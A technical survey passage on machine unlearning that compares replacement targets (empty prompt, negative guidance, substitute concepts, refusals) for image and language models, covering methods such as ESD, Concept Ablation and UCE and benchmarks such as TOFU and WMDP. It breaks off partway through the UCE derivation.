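# What an unlearned model should produce in place of the removed concept

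## What a replacement target is and how its effects are measured

Machine unlearning changes a trained model so that it no longer produces a particular concept or fact. Interest in it has grown because of privacy law, copyright disputes and worries about dangerous knowledge. Retraining a large model without the unwanted data is usually too expensive to do on request, so most methods adjust the weights of the finished model. People will still prompt that model for the removed concept or fact, and it will still produce some output. The output that a method trains the model to produce for those prompts is called the replacement target.

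Take two requests. An image generator should stop drawing English springers, a breed of spaniel, and a chatbot should stop giving out the biography of a certain author. The breed and the author are the removed concepts. For the prompt "a photo of an English springer", the image model could now draw:

- whatever it draws for an empty prompt (the unconditional output);
- some other named thing, such as a different spaniel or just a dog (a substitute concept);
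- noise, or an object picked at random;
- whatever a model that had never seen a springer would draw.

The language model has an extra option, because words can decline a question. Asked for the author's full name, it could:

- reply "I don't know" (a refusal target);
- invent a name;
- give every possible next word the same probability, which comes out as gibberish (a uniform target);
- reply as a model that had never read the biography would.

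The field's traditional ideal is an unlearned model that matches one retrained from scratch without the material. Yoon, Jun and No (2026) argue in *Position* that work with any other aim should not be called unlearning.

### The objective most methods share

Most methods minimise a sum of two terms. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, write it this way:

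$$\min_\theta \;\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_f)\in D_f}\; \ell(y_f \mid x;\theta)}_{\text{forget}} \;+\; \lambda\, \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y)\in D_r}\; \ell(y \mid x;\theta)}_{\text{retain}}$$

Here θ is the model's weights and x is a prompt. D_f is the forget set, the examples whose influence should be removed, and D_r is the retain set, the examples on which behaviour should stay the same. The loss ℓ is small when the model gives the output a high probability. The forget term moves the model's output on the removed concept towards the target y_f. The retain term, with a weight λ that the developer chooses, preserves behaviour on the retain set.

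The replacement target is y_f, and swapping one target for another changes only that symbol in the formula. Liu and colleagues collect several choices from earlier work. One method for removing Harry Potter trained the model on text that had "Skyball" where the books have "Quidditch". Other methods used "I don't know" as the target. Gradient ascent has no y_f because it only raises the loss on the true answer, which drives the model away from that answer without specifying a replacement. Liu and colleagues warn that swapped words blur the line between unlearning and hallucination, and that refusals can spread to questions outside the forget set.

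### What image and language models predict

Image models need their own version of the objective because they predict noise. A diffusion model starts from random noise and gradually removes the noise over many steps. At each step, the network takes the current noisy image z_t, the step number t and the text prompt c, and predicts the noise in the image, written ε(z_t, c, t). The sampler then removes some of that noise. Training adds known noise to real images, and the loss is the squared distance between the predicted noise and the true noise.

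Left to itself, such a model follows the prompt rather loosely. The standard remedy is classifier-free guidance, which Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, introduced. They blank out the prompt at random during training, so that a single network learns to predict noise both with a prompt and without one. At generation time the sampler combines the two predictions:

$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon(z_t, t) + \alpha\,\big(\epsilon(z_t, c, t) - \epsilon(z_t, t)\big), \qquad \alpha > 1$$

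The first term is the unconditional prediction. The difference in the large brackets is what the prompt adds to it, and α exaggerates that difference: at α = 3 the prompt's contribution counts three times. (Ho and Salimans write the same thing as (1 + w) times the conditional prediction minus w times the unconditional one, so α = 1 + w.)

With this notation, Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, give the image version of the shared objective. Leaving out z_t and t, which are the same throughout:

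$$\min_{\theta'} \;\; \|\epsilon_{\theta'}(c_e) - \epsilon_{\theta}(c_t)\|^2 \;+\; \|\epsilon_{\theta'}(c_n) - \epsilon_{\theta}(c_n)\|^2$$

Here θ is the frozen original model and θ′ is the copy being trained. When the prompt names the removed concept c_e, the copy learns to predict the noise that the original would predict for the replacement target c_t. The second term keeps the copy's output on a neutral prompt c_n unchanged.

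Given the text so far, a language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, where a token is a word or piece of a word. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, and the usual loss is the negative logarithm of that product. Training a model on the refusal target "I don't know" therefore means raising the probability of that answer after each question in the forget set.

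Some methods compare whole distributions over the next token, and for this they use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For distributions P and Q over tokens v,

$$\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_v P(v)\,\log\frac{P(v)}{Q(v)}$$

The KL divergence, KL(P‖Q), is zero when P and Q agree everywhere and grows as they differ more. Its value depends on the order of P and Q. If there are only two tokens, and P gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 while Q gives them 0.5 each, then KL(P‖Q) is about 0.37 and KL(Q‖P) is about 0.51. With the original model first, the penalty is heaviest where the new model gives almost no probability to a token that was likely under the original. With the new model first, it is heaviest where the new model gives high probability to a token that was unlikely under the original. Both orders are used as retain terms. *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) puts the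 original model first, and *A Closer Look at Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) puts the new one first.

### Leakage, collateral damage and detectability

Leakage is any removed content that someone can still get out of the model. For images, Bui and colleagues measure it with a classifier trained to recognise everyday objects. They generate 500 images from the removed concept's name and calculate the share in which the classifier ranks that concept among its top five predictions. After they removed "English springer" with an empty prompt as the target, the share was zero.

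For text, a common measure is ROUGE-L recall, roughly the share of the true answer's words that appear in the model's reply in the right order. It is easy to compute but a bit crude. Llama-2-7B, an open language model, scored 0.36 on questions about Maini and colleagues' invented authors before it was trained on any text about them, and 0.98 afterwards. A reply can match the phrasing of an answer while missing the fact, so a score of 0.36 here does not indicate leakage. *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) tested the measure on 30 models that had learned a set of facts and 30 that had not. When one model was picked at random from each group, the one that had learned the facts scored higher about 79% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

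ROUGE also scores only the reply the model gives. Maini and colleagues point out that an unlearned model may give a wrong reply and still assign the true answer the same probability as before unlearning. The amount of leakage found also depends on how thoroughly someone tests for it. Dorna and colleagues cite an experiment in which rewording the questions raised the scores of supposedly unlearned models tenfold.

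Collateral damage is the loss of quality or knowledge on anything the model was meant to keep. Bui and colleagues measure it by running the same classifier on other prompts and recording how far each score falls. Removing the springer lowered the scores of the four other dog breeds in their test, while the scores of most unrelated objects hardly changed. The exceptions were "bell cote" and "oboe", which the original model drew recognisably only about 60% of the time.

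The usual check for language models is MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across academic subjects, but its average score can hide large losses in individual subjects. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) removed hazardous biology and cybersecurity knowledge from the model Zephyr-7B. Its MMLU score fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%, but its scores on virology and computer security, the subjects closest to the removed material, fell steeply.

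Detectability is how well an observer can tell that a model was unlearned, or what was removed from it. *Unlearning Isn't Invisible* (Chen, Pal and colleagues, 2026) trains a classifier to tell unlearned models from originals, using either the models' written replies or their internal activations. The classifier can be right more than 90% of the time, even on prompts unrelated to the removed material. In *Identifying Unlearned Data in LLMs via Membership Inference Attacks*, Deepak, Mou and colleagues (2025) measure how well an observer can tell what was removed. Across 258 unlearned models, they identified the examples in the forget set with up to 99% accuracy.

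A target that does well on one of these measures can do badly on another. Suppose a chatbot has learned the biographies of 200 authors, and its developer then trains it to say "I don't know" to questions about 20 of them. The refusals hide the answers, so ROUGE falls close to zero and the model scores very well on leakage. But anyone who asks about all 200 authors can identify the 20 from the refusals. An invented answer is less conspicuous because it looks like any other reply, but it is false. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, an unlearned model names an author born in Kuwait City as Fatima Al-Sabah, when the correct answer is Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti. That author is fictional, but a similar answer about a real author would be a false statement about a real person.

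### TOFU and WMDP

Much of the evidence on language models comes from two benchmarks that are still in regular use. For example, the method paper *ICCU* (2026) reports results on both and uses MMLU to measure general ability.

TOFU, the benchmark of Maini and colleagues, contains 20 question-and-answer pairs about each of 200 fictitious authors. GPT-4 wrote the pairs from attributes such as birthplace, genre and the parents' jobs. Because the authors do not exist, a model can learn about them only through further training (fine-tuning) on these pairs. The experimenter fine-tunes a model on all 200 authors, then attempts to remove its knowledge of 2, 10 or 20 of them. Questions about the remaining authors, real authors and general facts measure whether the removal also damages other knowledge. The benchmark combines nine scores from these questions into "model utility" using a harmonic mean,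 so one very low score lowers the result sharply.

The fictitious setting also makes the ideal affordable, because fine-tuning a second model on the retained authors alone is cheap. TOFU compares the unlearned model with this reference through the truth ratio:

$$R = \frac{\text{average probability of five false answers}}{\text{probability of a reworded true answer}}$$

with each probability adjusted for the length of the answer. One question asks in which genre Carmen Montenegro writes. The reworded true answer says historical fiction, and one of the false ones says romance. A statistical test then asks whether the ratios from the two models could come from the same distribution. Its p-value is the "forget quality", and a value below 0.05 means that the test can tell the models apart. Even with only two authors to remove, none of the four methods in the original paper got above 0.05.

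Li and colleagues built WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, to measure hazardous knowledge in biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. The first version had 4,157 multiple-choice questions, and later papers use a set of 3,668. Each question has four options, so guessing gives 25%. The model learned this knowledge in its original training, and retraining it without that knowledge is too expensive, so there is no retrained model to compare with. An unlearning method succeeds if it brings accuracy on WMDP close to 25% without lowering the model's MMLU score. Li and colleagues' method took Zephyr-7B from 65.5% to 29.3% on the biology questions. LLMU, an earlier method, lowered biology accuracy only to 59.5% and reduced the model's MMLU score to 45.2%.

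To score WMDP, the evaluator takes whichever of A, B, C and D the model assigns the highest probability, regardless of what it would have written in free text. A model trained to reply "I don't know" therefore still yields a letter, which may well be correct. This means WMDP can show leakage that a refusal would hide from a person in a chat.

Results on TOFU may also overstate how well a method unlearns. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (Chew, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared real faces and landmarks with invented ones taught by fine-tuning, in two models that take both images and text. Under identical unlearning settings, the models' knowledge of the invented material dropped sharply within the first pass over the data, while knowledge from original training faded much more slowly.

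### Why comparisons of whole methods say little about the target

Most papers compare their own complete method with other complete methods, so the replacement target is only one of several differences. In *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* (2026), for example, ESD trains for 200 iterations per removal, while a method that maps the removed concept to a substitute trains for 100 at the same learning rate. A third method calculates its new weights in a single step, and a fourth usually trains for 2,000 iterations at a far lower learning rate. If ESD leaked less than the substitute method in such a comparison, the cause could be the target or the extra 100 iterations.

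The choice of layers alone can change the outcome. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023) introduced ESD in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*. To remove Van Gogh's style, they trained different parts of the network with the same objective. Training the cross-attention layers, which take in the text of the prompt, left other artists' styles almost untouched, while training the remaining layers also removed traces of Van Gogh from many other styles. Someone who saw only the images might well have attributed this difference to the replacement target.

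The learning rate can reverse the ranking of two methods. Chew and colleagues ran KL Min and RMU on the same model with shared settings. At a learning rate of 0.00001, RMU did clearly better and KL Min seemed to have no effect. At 0.00005, KL Min did much better than RMU. The procedure behind a method's name can also vary. Dorna and colleagues found that NPO, a popular relative of gradient ascent, was formulated one way on TOFU and another way on a different benchmark.

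To isolate the effect of the target, an experiment must change only the target. Bui and colleagues did this by removing the same concept seven times, mapping it to a synonym, two closely related concepts, the general category, two unrelated things and the empty prompt. They repeated this for five groups of objects. Even so, a single learning rate may suit one target better than another, as it did with KL Min and RMU, so a small difference between two targets tested at the same setting is weak evidence that either is better.

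## The unconditional output in image models

The simplest replacement target for an image model is the output it already gives for an empty prompt. Kim, Jung and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Safe Self-Distillation of Internet-Scale Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, used this target to remove nudity from Stable Diffusion, an open image generator. Leaving out the noisy image and the step number as before, their loss is

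$$\big\|\,\epsilon_{\theta'}(c_e) - \mathrm{sg}[\epsilon_{\theta'}(\varnothing)]\,\big\|^2$$

Here c_e is the prompt that names the removed concept and ∅ is the empty prompt. The stop-gradient, sg, makes each update treat the unconditional prediction as a constant, so the prediction for "nudity" moves towards it and not the other way round.

The method needs no training images. In each iteration, the model starts from random noise and denoises part of the way towards a picture of "nudity", and the loss compares the two predictions for that partly denoised picture. Kim and colleagues also keep a second copy of the model, whose weights are a slow-moving average of the trained copy's, and use it as the final model. On prompts such as "Japan body" and "Germany body", the original model drew nudity 74% of the time and the averaged copy 1.7%.

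### What the model draws instead

If the model's prediction is the same with the concept's name as with no prompt, the difference that classifier-free guidance multiplies is zero. The name then has no effect, and the model produces the image it would have produced from the same starting noise without a prompt.

An image model's unconditional output could be almost anything. Ho and Salimans blank out captions for images of every kind, so the unconditional prediction has to cover the whole training set. For an ideal model, it is an average of the predictions for every possible caption, weighted by how well each caption fits the noisy image so far. As shapes emerge from the noise, fewer captions fit, so the finished picture is a particular landscape or portrait rather than a blend. Which picture emerges depends on the starting noise.

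The quality of the unconditional output also varies. In *Self-Rectifying Diffusion Sampling with Perturbed-Attention Guidance*, Ahn, Cho and colleagues (2024) found that images made without guidance often have a collapsed structure. Without a prompt, the model has little direction in the early steps and may leave out eyes or a nose. In *Unconditional Priors Matter! Improving Conditional Generation of Fine-Tuned Diffusion Models*, Phunyaphibarn, Lee and colleagues (2025) point out that developers typically blank only 5–20% of the captions during training, although the unconditional prediction is harder to learn than the conditional one. In their tests, Stable Diffusion still gave plausible images for an empty prompt, but several models fine-tuned from it for narrower tasks did not. Anyone removing a concept from one of those fine-tuned models by training towards its unconditional output would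 be using a poor target.

Most real prompts contain more than the concept's name, and the other words still affect the image. After Kim and colleagues removed nudity, the prompt "Japan body" still produced Japanese backgrounds and clothing. After they removed Van Gogh's style, they tried "Sunflowers by Vincent van Gogh". The averaged copy produced sunflowers in some other style, while the trained copy's images became more like photographs. With too much training, the trained copy could produce geometric patterns or blank backgrounds, possibly because no term in the loss keeps the unconditional prediction fixed, so it can change along with the model's other predictions.

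### How Erased Stable Diffusion pushes away from the concept

The training data usually include the removed concept, so the unconditional output does too. If one training image in a hundred shows nudity, roughly one empty-prompt image in a hundred should as well. Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), the method of Gandikota and colleagues, aims to make the concept rarer than that. They begin with the distribution of images they want:

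$$P_{\text{new}}(x) \;\propto\; \frac{P(x)}{P(c_e \mid x)^{\eta}}$$

P(x) is the probability that the original model draws image x without a prompt, and P(c_e | x) is the probability that x shows the removed concept. The developer chooses the strength η (eta). At η = 1, an image with a 10% chance of showing the concept gains nine times as much weight as one with a 90% chance.

A diffusion model works with noise predictions, so this formula needs translating. Apart from a scaling factor and a minus sign, the predicted noise is the gradient of the log-probability, meaning the direction in which the image would become more probable. Taking logarithms turns the division into a subtraction. Bayes' rule says that P(c_e | x) is proportional to P(x | c_e)/P(x), so its gradient is the conditional prediction minus the unconditional one. The target is therefore

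$$\epsilon_{\text{target}} = \epsilon_\theta(\varnothing) - \eta\,\big[\epsilon_\theta(c_e) - \epsilon_\theta(\varnothing)\big]$$

The bracketed term is the difference that guidance normally adds, and subtracting it is called negative guidance. With η = 0, the target is the unconditional output. With a positive η, the target lies beyond the unconditional output, in the direction away from the concept.

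Each training step goes as follows:

1. The copy being trained partly denoises an image, using the concept's name as the prompt.
2. The frozen original predicts the noise in that image twice, with the concept's name and with an empty prompt.
3. The formula combines the two predictions into the target.
4. The update moves the copy's own prediction for the concept's name towards the target.

Gandikota and colleagues repeat this 1,000 times, with one image each time.

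Take an "image" of just two pixels, with current values (5, 5). Suppose the original model predicts noise of (1, 2) for an empty prompt and (3, 1) for the concept, so the difference is (2, −1). Suppose also that the sampler simply subtracts a tenth of the predicted noise. (Real samplers rescale the image as well.)

| Prediction used | Predicted noise | Image after the step |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, concept's name | (3, 1) | (4.7, 4.9) |
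| Target with η = 0 | (1, 2) | (4.9, 4.8) |
| Target with η = 1 | (−1, 3) | (5.1, 4.7) |
| Target with η = 3 | (−5, 5) | (5.5, 4.5) |

The concept's name moves the image by (−0.2, +0.1) from the unconditional result of (4.9, 4.8). The target moves it in the opposite direction, equally far with η = 1 and three times as far with η = 3.

Guidance then enlarges the push when the model generates an image. Suppose the copy has learned the η = 1 target perfectly and its unconditional prediction has not changed. At a guidance scale of 7.5, which Gandikota and colleagues use in their tests, the predicted noise becomes (1, 2) + 7.5 × (−2, 1) = (−14, 9.5). With η = 0 there is no push to enlarge, and Kim and colleagues count this as an advantage of the plain unconditional target. They also argue that when a developer removes many concepts at once, pushes in different directions can cancel each other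 out.

On the "body" prompts, 1.7% of the images from Kim and colleagues' method were nude, compared with 14% from the better of two ESD versions (η = 3). When they removed 20 harmful concepts together, the figures were 13% and 47%. Their method also has the averaged copy, which ESD lacks, so the difference in targets may not explain the whole gap.

Gandikota and colleagues ran a cleaner test of the push itself, in which they removed nudity three times and changed only η:

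| η | Nudity removed | Drop in recognisable objects |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 7% |
| 3 | 88% | 14% |
| 10 | 92% | 34% |

Raising η from 1 to 10 removes a little more nudity but does about five times as much damage to ordinary objects. The test did not include η = 0, so it can't show the effect of going from 0 to 1. *Obliviate* (2026) applies the same target to image models that generate pictures token by token, as language models generate text, and reports a similar trade-off. For Liquid, values of 2 to 3 worked best. For EMU3-GEN, larger values removed more, but image quality fell sharply.

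### Styles, nudity and the choice of layers

The ESD-x version of ESD trains only the cross-attention layers, and ESD-u trains all the others. In pictures of a car that Gandikota and colleagues use to illustrate the difference, the cross-attention layers contribute to the car only when the prompt contains the word "car", whereas the self-attention layers, which ESD-u trains, contribute to it either way.

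An artist's style usually appears because the prompt names the artist, so ESD-x is suited to removing it. Nudity often appears without being requested, so Gandikota and colleagues recommend ESD-u for removing it. They tested both methods on I2P, a set of 4,703 prompts that tend to produce inappropriate images even though many of the prompts don't mention anything explicit. With η = 3, classifiers flagged 12% of the images in the sexual category after ESD-u and 23% after ESD-x, compared with 35% for the original model.

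Kim and colleagues found the reverse. On their "body" prompts, 43% of images were nude after ESD-u and 14% after ESD-x. The prompts may well explain the disagreement, because they all contain the word "body", which is close in meaning to "nudity", and ESD-x trains the cross-attention layers, which process the prompt's words. Training those layers does affect related wording. When Gandikota and colleagues used ESD-x to remove paraphrases such as "A famous landmark of Paris", the number of images showing the Eiffel Tower fell from 79 in 100 to an average of 38.

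### ESD's results in 2023 and since

The original Stable Diffusion produced 796 images with exposed body parts on the I2P prompts, and ESD-u with η = 1 produced 134. Stable Diffusion 2.0, whose developers had filtered explicit images out of the training data and retrained using 150,000 GPU-hours, produced 417. For styles, 13 people rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that an image was by a given artist. Real works by the artists averaged only 3.85, Stable Diffusion's imitations averaged 3.21, and its imitations after ESD-x averaged 1.12.

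Whole objects were harder to remove. Gandikota and colleagues removed ten classes of object, one at a time, and on average a classifier's recognition of the removed class fell from 78% of images to 13%. Recognition of the other nine classes also fell, from 78% to 63%. The classifier still recognised churches in 54% of images after their removal, because the model had learned to leave out crosses but still drew the building. Removing the French horn eliminated it almost completely, but reduced recognition of the other classes from 76% to 49%.

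Later tests have shown worse results. *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Saha, Saha and colleagues, 2025) used 5,056 prompts that combine everyday objects with attributes, such as "small red metallic car". After ESD, the removed concept still appeared in about a third of the images whose prompts included it, and accuracy on concepts the model should have kept fell from 92% to about 54%. Five other methods had broadly similar problems, so the target is probably not the main cause. Crafted prompts can recover even more of what was removed.

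### Where and when the push goes wrong

ESD subtracts the same multiple of the difference between the two predictions for every image. In *Dynamic Negative Guidance of Diffusion Models*, Koulischer, Deleu and colleagues (2024) analyse the same formula as a way of steering a model while it generates. The difference tends to be largest when the image is least like the concept, so the push is strongest where it is least needed. Dividing by P(c_e | x) is also a problem. At η = 1, it multiplies an image's weight by a million if the image has a one-in-a-million chance of showing the concept. The total weight can be infinite, and then the formula doesn't define a probability distribution. In a one-dimensional example, a constant push failed completely to reproduce the desired distribution, although Koulischer and colleagues caution that the failure may not be as bad in high dimensions.

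Their remedy multiplies the push by p/(1 − p), where p is the estimated probability that the image is turning into the concept. At p = 0.01 the factor is about 0.01, and at p = 0.9 it is 9. *ContrastiveCFG* (2024) describes a similar ideal, in which the push shrinks to zero for unrelated images, leaving plain unconditional sampling. But the factor is hard to estimate well. *Concept Removal Guidance* (2026) notes that it becomes extremely sensitive to p when p is close to 1. An estimate of 0.99 gives a factor of 99, while an estimate of 0.999 gives 999.

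Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Set You Straight*, object to pushing the model away from a concept from the first step of generation. A diffusion model settles the layout of a picture in its first few steps and fills in the details later. If it pushes away from "cat" before there is a plausible picture of anything, the sample may leave the range of natural images and never return. In their examples, ESD's replacements for a cat often had visual artefacts or strange content. *All but One* (2023) had already criticised ESD for tending to map removed concepts to completely unrelated ones.

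Li and colleagues' method, ANT, changes direction partway through. Writing δ for the difference between the original's conditional and unconditional predictions, its target is

$$\epsilon_{\text{target}} = \begin{cases} \epsilon_\theta(\varnothing) + \eta\,\delta & \text{before the switch} \\ \epsilon_\theta(\varnothing) - \eta\,\delta & \text{after the switch} \end{cases}$$

At η = 1, the target before the switch is the original model's prediction for the removed concept, so the image starts out as it would in the original model. ANT's loss has two more terms, which keep the unconditional prediction unchanged before and after the switch. Without these terms, training on one concept can shift the unconditional prediction and disturb many other concepts, because all prompts share the same weights.

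Li and colleagues got the idea from experiments in which they reversed the guidance partway through generation in an unmodified model. Generation runs from step 50 down to step 1. When they switched at a suitable step, a doctor became a model or an old person became middle-aged, and the image still looked natural. Switching at step 45 broke up the image's structure, while switching at step 25 changed only fine details. For training, they chose step 43 for nudity, 40 for celebrities and 47 for art styles. With these settings, the model pushes away from the concept for 80–94% of the steps, although Li and colleagues describe the reversal as happening in the "mid-to-late" stages.

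ANT's main result is on nudity. A detector found 743 exposed body parts in the original model's images for the I2P prompts, 123 after ESD-u and 23 after ANT. However, ANT also trains only the weights it finds to matter for the concept across many prompts and random seeds. When Li and colleagues trained the whole main network with the same loss, the count was 295, which is worse than ESD-u, so the 23 can't be attributed to the change of direction. Kim and colleagues' method, which uses the plain unconditional target, scored 41 in the same comparison.

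The celebrity experiment is more informative about the target. Li and colleagues removed 100 celebrities, kept another 100, and measured how often a face recogniser identified each group. They trained a small add-on to the network for each removed celebrity and merged the add-ons afterwards, a procedure they took from an earlier method called MACE. They then varied the loss:

| Method | Removed celebrities recognised | Kept celebrities recognised |
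|---|---|---|
| Original model | 96.5% | 93.9% |
| ESD-u | 4.1% | 39.1% |
| Add-ons, push away at every step | 1.9% | 77.9% |
| Add-ons, push away only after the switch | 3.1% | 80.9% |
| Add-ons, full ANT loss | 4.3% | 88.1% |

ESD also pushes away at every step, so most of ESD-u's collateral damage in this test seems to come from how it trains the network and not from its target. Restricting the push to the later steps raised retention by only three percentage points. Li and colleagues suspect this is because the same weights serve every step, so training on late steps also alters the early ones. The full loss raised retention by another seven points, with slightly more leakage. MACE itself, which maps removed concepts to substitutes, had the same leakage as ANT and kept 84.6%.

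For 100 art styles, ANT's advantage over MACE was very small. ANT removed the unwanted styles more thoroughly but did more damage to the others. The objection to pushing away from the concept starting at the first step looks right, but the measured benefit of avoiding this is modest. ANT's tests covered only diffusion models with the older U-Net design.

### What the empty prompt contains

The main attraction of the unconditional output, with or without a push, is that nobody has to choose a substitute. "Grumpy Cat" can become "cat", but as Kim and colleagues point out, it is unclear what should replace "violence" or "nudity". The target also comes from the model itself, which is especially useful where examples are expensive. *FADE* (2026) uses ESD's target to remove concepts from video models because videos cleanly free of a concept would be costly to collect and hard even to define. To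 test whether a well-chosen substitute would do less damage, Bui and colleagues compared the empty prompt with six named targets.

With negative guidance, the developer must still choose how to word the removed concept. In *AEGIS*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) found that removing "nudity" with ESD changed the model's predictions for "naked" considerably but those for "sexual" and "erotic" much less. They replaced the word in the target's formula with a learned embedding (a list of numbers that stands in for a word) nearer the centre of this group of meanings. Of a set of prompts that had reliably produced nudity in the original model, 20% still did so after ordinary ESD, compared with 6% when the learned embedding was used.

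The empty prompt is not neutral either, because it represents the training data as a whole, including whatever those data over-represent. There is little evidence on the empty prompt itself, and the closest comes from audits of short, neutral prompts. *When Cars Have Stereotypes* (2025) compared the images that several models produced for prompts such as "generate a car" with the images they produced when the prompt also mentioned a demographic group. The images from neutral prompts looked most like those from prompts that mentioned middle-aged people, white people or men. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) prompted two commercial generators with "a person", "someone" and similar terms, and found strong demographic skews that differed between the two. If a developer removes a named woman from a model and the unconditional output takes her place, the people who appear instead will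 probably reflect that model's demographic skews.

The defaults could also make the replacements more alike than random draws from the training data would be. *An Exploration of Default Images in Text-to-Image Generation* (Simonen, Kiviniemi and Johnston, 2025) studied more than 750,000 images from Midjourney, a commercial generator. It found that prompts with terms unknown to the model often produced the same few images, even when the prompts were unrelated. If unlearning removes a name's meaning, the name might behave like one of those unknown terms, though the study did not test unlearned models.

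## A substitute concept and how image models are taught the swap

Someone who asks for Grumpy Cat, a cat famous online for its permanent frown, would probably rather get an ordinary cat than a random picture. An unlearned model can therefore produce a substitute concept, usually a broader category, such as "cat" for "Grumpy Cat", "robot" for "R2D2", or "painting" for Van Gogh's style.

A substitute concept gives the removed name the effect of another word, so "Grumpy Cat" affects the picture the same way "cat" does. With an empty prompt as the target, the removed name has no effect.

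Papers choose the substitute in different ways. *Differential Vector Erasure* (2026) uses "a painting" for every artist's style. For objects, it asks a language model for the next broader category or, if none is clear, for something of the same kind that looks distinctly different. Other papers choose more loosely. For the tench, a freshwater fish, *Concept Erasure via Attention Redirection* uses "fish", while *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses "cucumber", following suggestions from ChatGPT. For the English springer, *Attention Redirection* uses "golden retriever" and *Double Projections* uses "cat". Results from different papers may therefore differ partly because of the substitutes.

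### Concept Ablation

Kumari, Shechtman and colleagues (2023), in *Ablating Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, introduced an early method of this kind, Concept Ablation. Its aim is that the new model's images for the removed concept should have the same distribution as the original model's images for the substitute. Kumari and colleagues measure the gap with the KL divergence, putting the original model first:

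$$\mathrm{KL}\big(P_\theta(\text{images}\mid c_t)\;\big\|\;P_{\theta'}(\text{images}\mid c_e)\big)$$

Here c_t is a prompt with the substitute, such as "photo of a cat", and c_e is the same prompt with the removed concept. "Images" includes all the partly denoised versions along the way, so the divergence splits into a sum over denoising steps. At each step, the sampler draws a slightly cleaner image from a normal distribution with a fixed variance, and the predicted noise determines its mean. The KL divergence between two normal distributions with the same variance is proportional to the squared distance between their means. That leaves a squared difference between two noise predictions:

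$$w_t\,\big\|\,\epsilon_{\theta}(c_t) - \epsilon_{\theta'}(c_e)\,\big\|^2$$

where w_t is a weight for step t. This is the forget term of the image objective that Bui and colleagues give, with "cat" as the target.

In this version, a frozen copy of the original model supplies the target. Keeping two large networks in memory is expensive, however, so in practice Kumari and colleagues let the network being trained supply its own target, with a stop-gradient:

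$$w_t\,\big\|\,\mathrm{sg}[\epsilon_{\theta'}(c_t)] - \epsilon_{\theta'}(c_e)\,\big\|^2$$

Kim and colleagues' loss for the empty prompt has the same form. Replacing "Grumpy Cat" with "cat" works only if the network's prediction for "cat" stays roughly the same during training. Since "Grumpy Cat" contains the word "cat", training on one phrase can easily alter the other. To prevent this, Kumari and colleagues add the ordinary diffusion loss on pictures of cats paired with "cat" prompts.

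To remove Grumpy Cat, they proceed as follows:

1. ChatGPT writes 200 prompts that contain the word "cat".
2. The original model generates 1,000 images from these prompts.
3. A second version of each prompt has "Grumpy Cat" in place of "cat".
4. Each update adds noise to some of the cat images and moves the network's prediction for the "Grumpy Cat" prompt towards its prediction for the "cat" prompt.

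The training takes about five minutes per concept.

Kumari and colleagues call this the model-based variant. Their noise-based variant skips the second prediction. It pairs the cat images with "Grumpy Cat" prompts and trains the network as usual to predict the added noise. In principle both variants teach the same predictions, because an ideal model's prediction for "cat" is the average of the noise that could have produced the noisy cat picture. A single noise sample is a much rougher guide than that average, which probably explains why the noise-based variant learned more slowly. It also did worse on the cartoon fish Nemo and on R2D2.

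They also tried adding noise to pictures of the removed concept instead of pictures of the substitute. This worked slightly worse for characters and slightly better for styles. With Van Gogh, it also removed some famous paintings that the standard version missed.

### What Concept Ablation achieved

In 2023, the most striking results were on memorised images, where a prompt makes the model reproduce a training picture almost exactly. The substitutes were paraphrases of the prompt that rarely triggered the copy. Across eight such prompts, the share of near-copies fell from 60.1% to 0.3%. General image quality hardly changed, with the models' average FID, a statistical distance between generated images and real photographs, rising from 16.35 to 16.99 (lower is better).

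A substitute can also be used to remove a combination of concepts. Kumari and colleagues mapped "kids with guns" to "kids", and the model could still draw children and guns separately. If they had mapped it to an empty prompt instead, the children would probably have disappeared from the images for "kids with guns" too.

Some prompts still produced the removed concept after the swap. After Kumari and colleagues removed Van Gogh's style, "starry night painting" still produced his painting, although they could remove that phrase in a further step. When they trained only the text embedding of the name, small spelling mistakes brought the concept back. Training the cross-attention layers made the removal more robust to misspellings. Removing Van Gogh's style also sometimes slightly degraded Monet's.

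Concept Ablation looks weaker in later comparisons. *Erasing Without Collateral Damage* (Upman, Jain and Gowda, 2026) reproduces results from an earlier evaluation that used the CLIP score, which measures how well an image matches a text. When Snoopy was the removed concept, Concept Ablation lowered the images' score for "Snoopy" from 28.5 to 25.4, while a newer method, AdaVD, lowered it to 20.3. For Bruce Lee, Concept Ablation raised the score slightly, from 30.8 to 31.4.

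### Unified Concept Editing

*Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues, 2023) introduces UCE, a method that makes the swap without training. UCE calculates new weights for the cross-attention layers directly, which takes less than a minute.

A text encoder turns each token of the prompt into an embedding. Each cross-attention layer then multiplies the embedding by one matrix to get a key, which determines which parts of the image the token affects, and by another to get a value, which determines what the token contributes there. If the name of the removed concept produces the same keys and values as the name of the substitute, the image network processes both names identically.

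UCE applies the same formula to both matrices. Let W₀ be the original matrix and W the new one. The embeddings of the removed concepts are c_i, those of their substitutes are s_i, and those of the concepts to preserve are p_j:

$$\min_W \;\; \underbrace{\sum_i \|W c_i - W_0 s_i\|^2}_{\text{swap}} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_j \|W p_j - W_0 p_j\|^2}_{\text{preserve}}$$

The first term is small when each removed concept gives the output that its substitute used to give. The second is small when each preserved concept gives the same output as before. Setting the derivative with respect to W to zero and collecting the terms that contain W gives the solution in one step:

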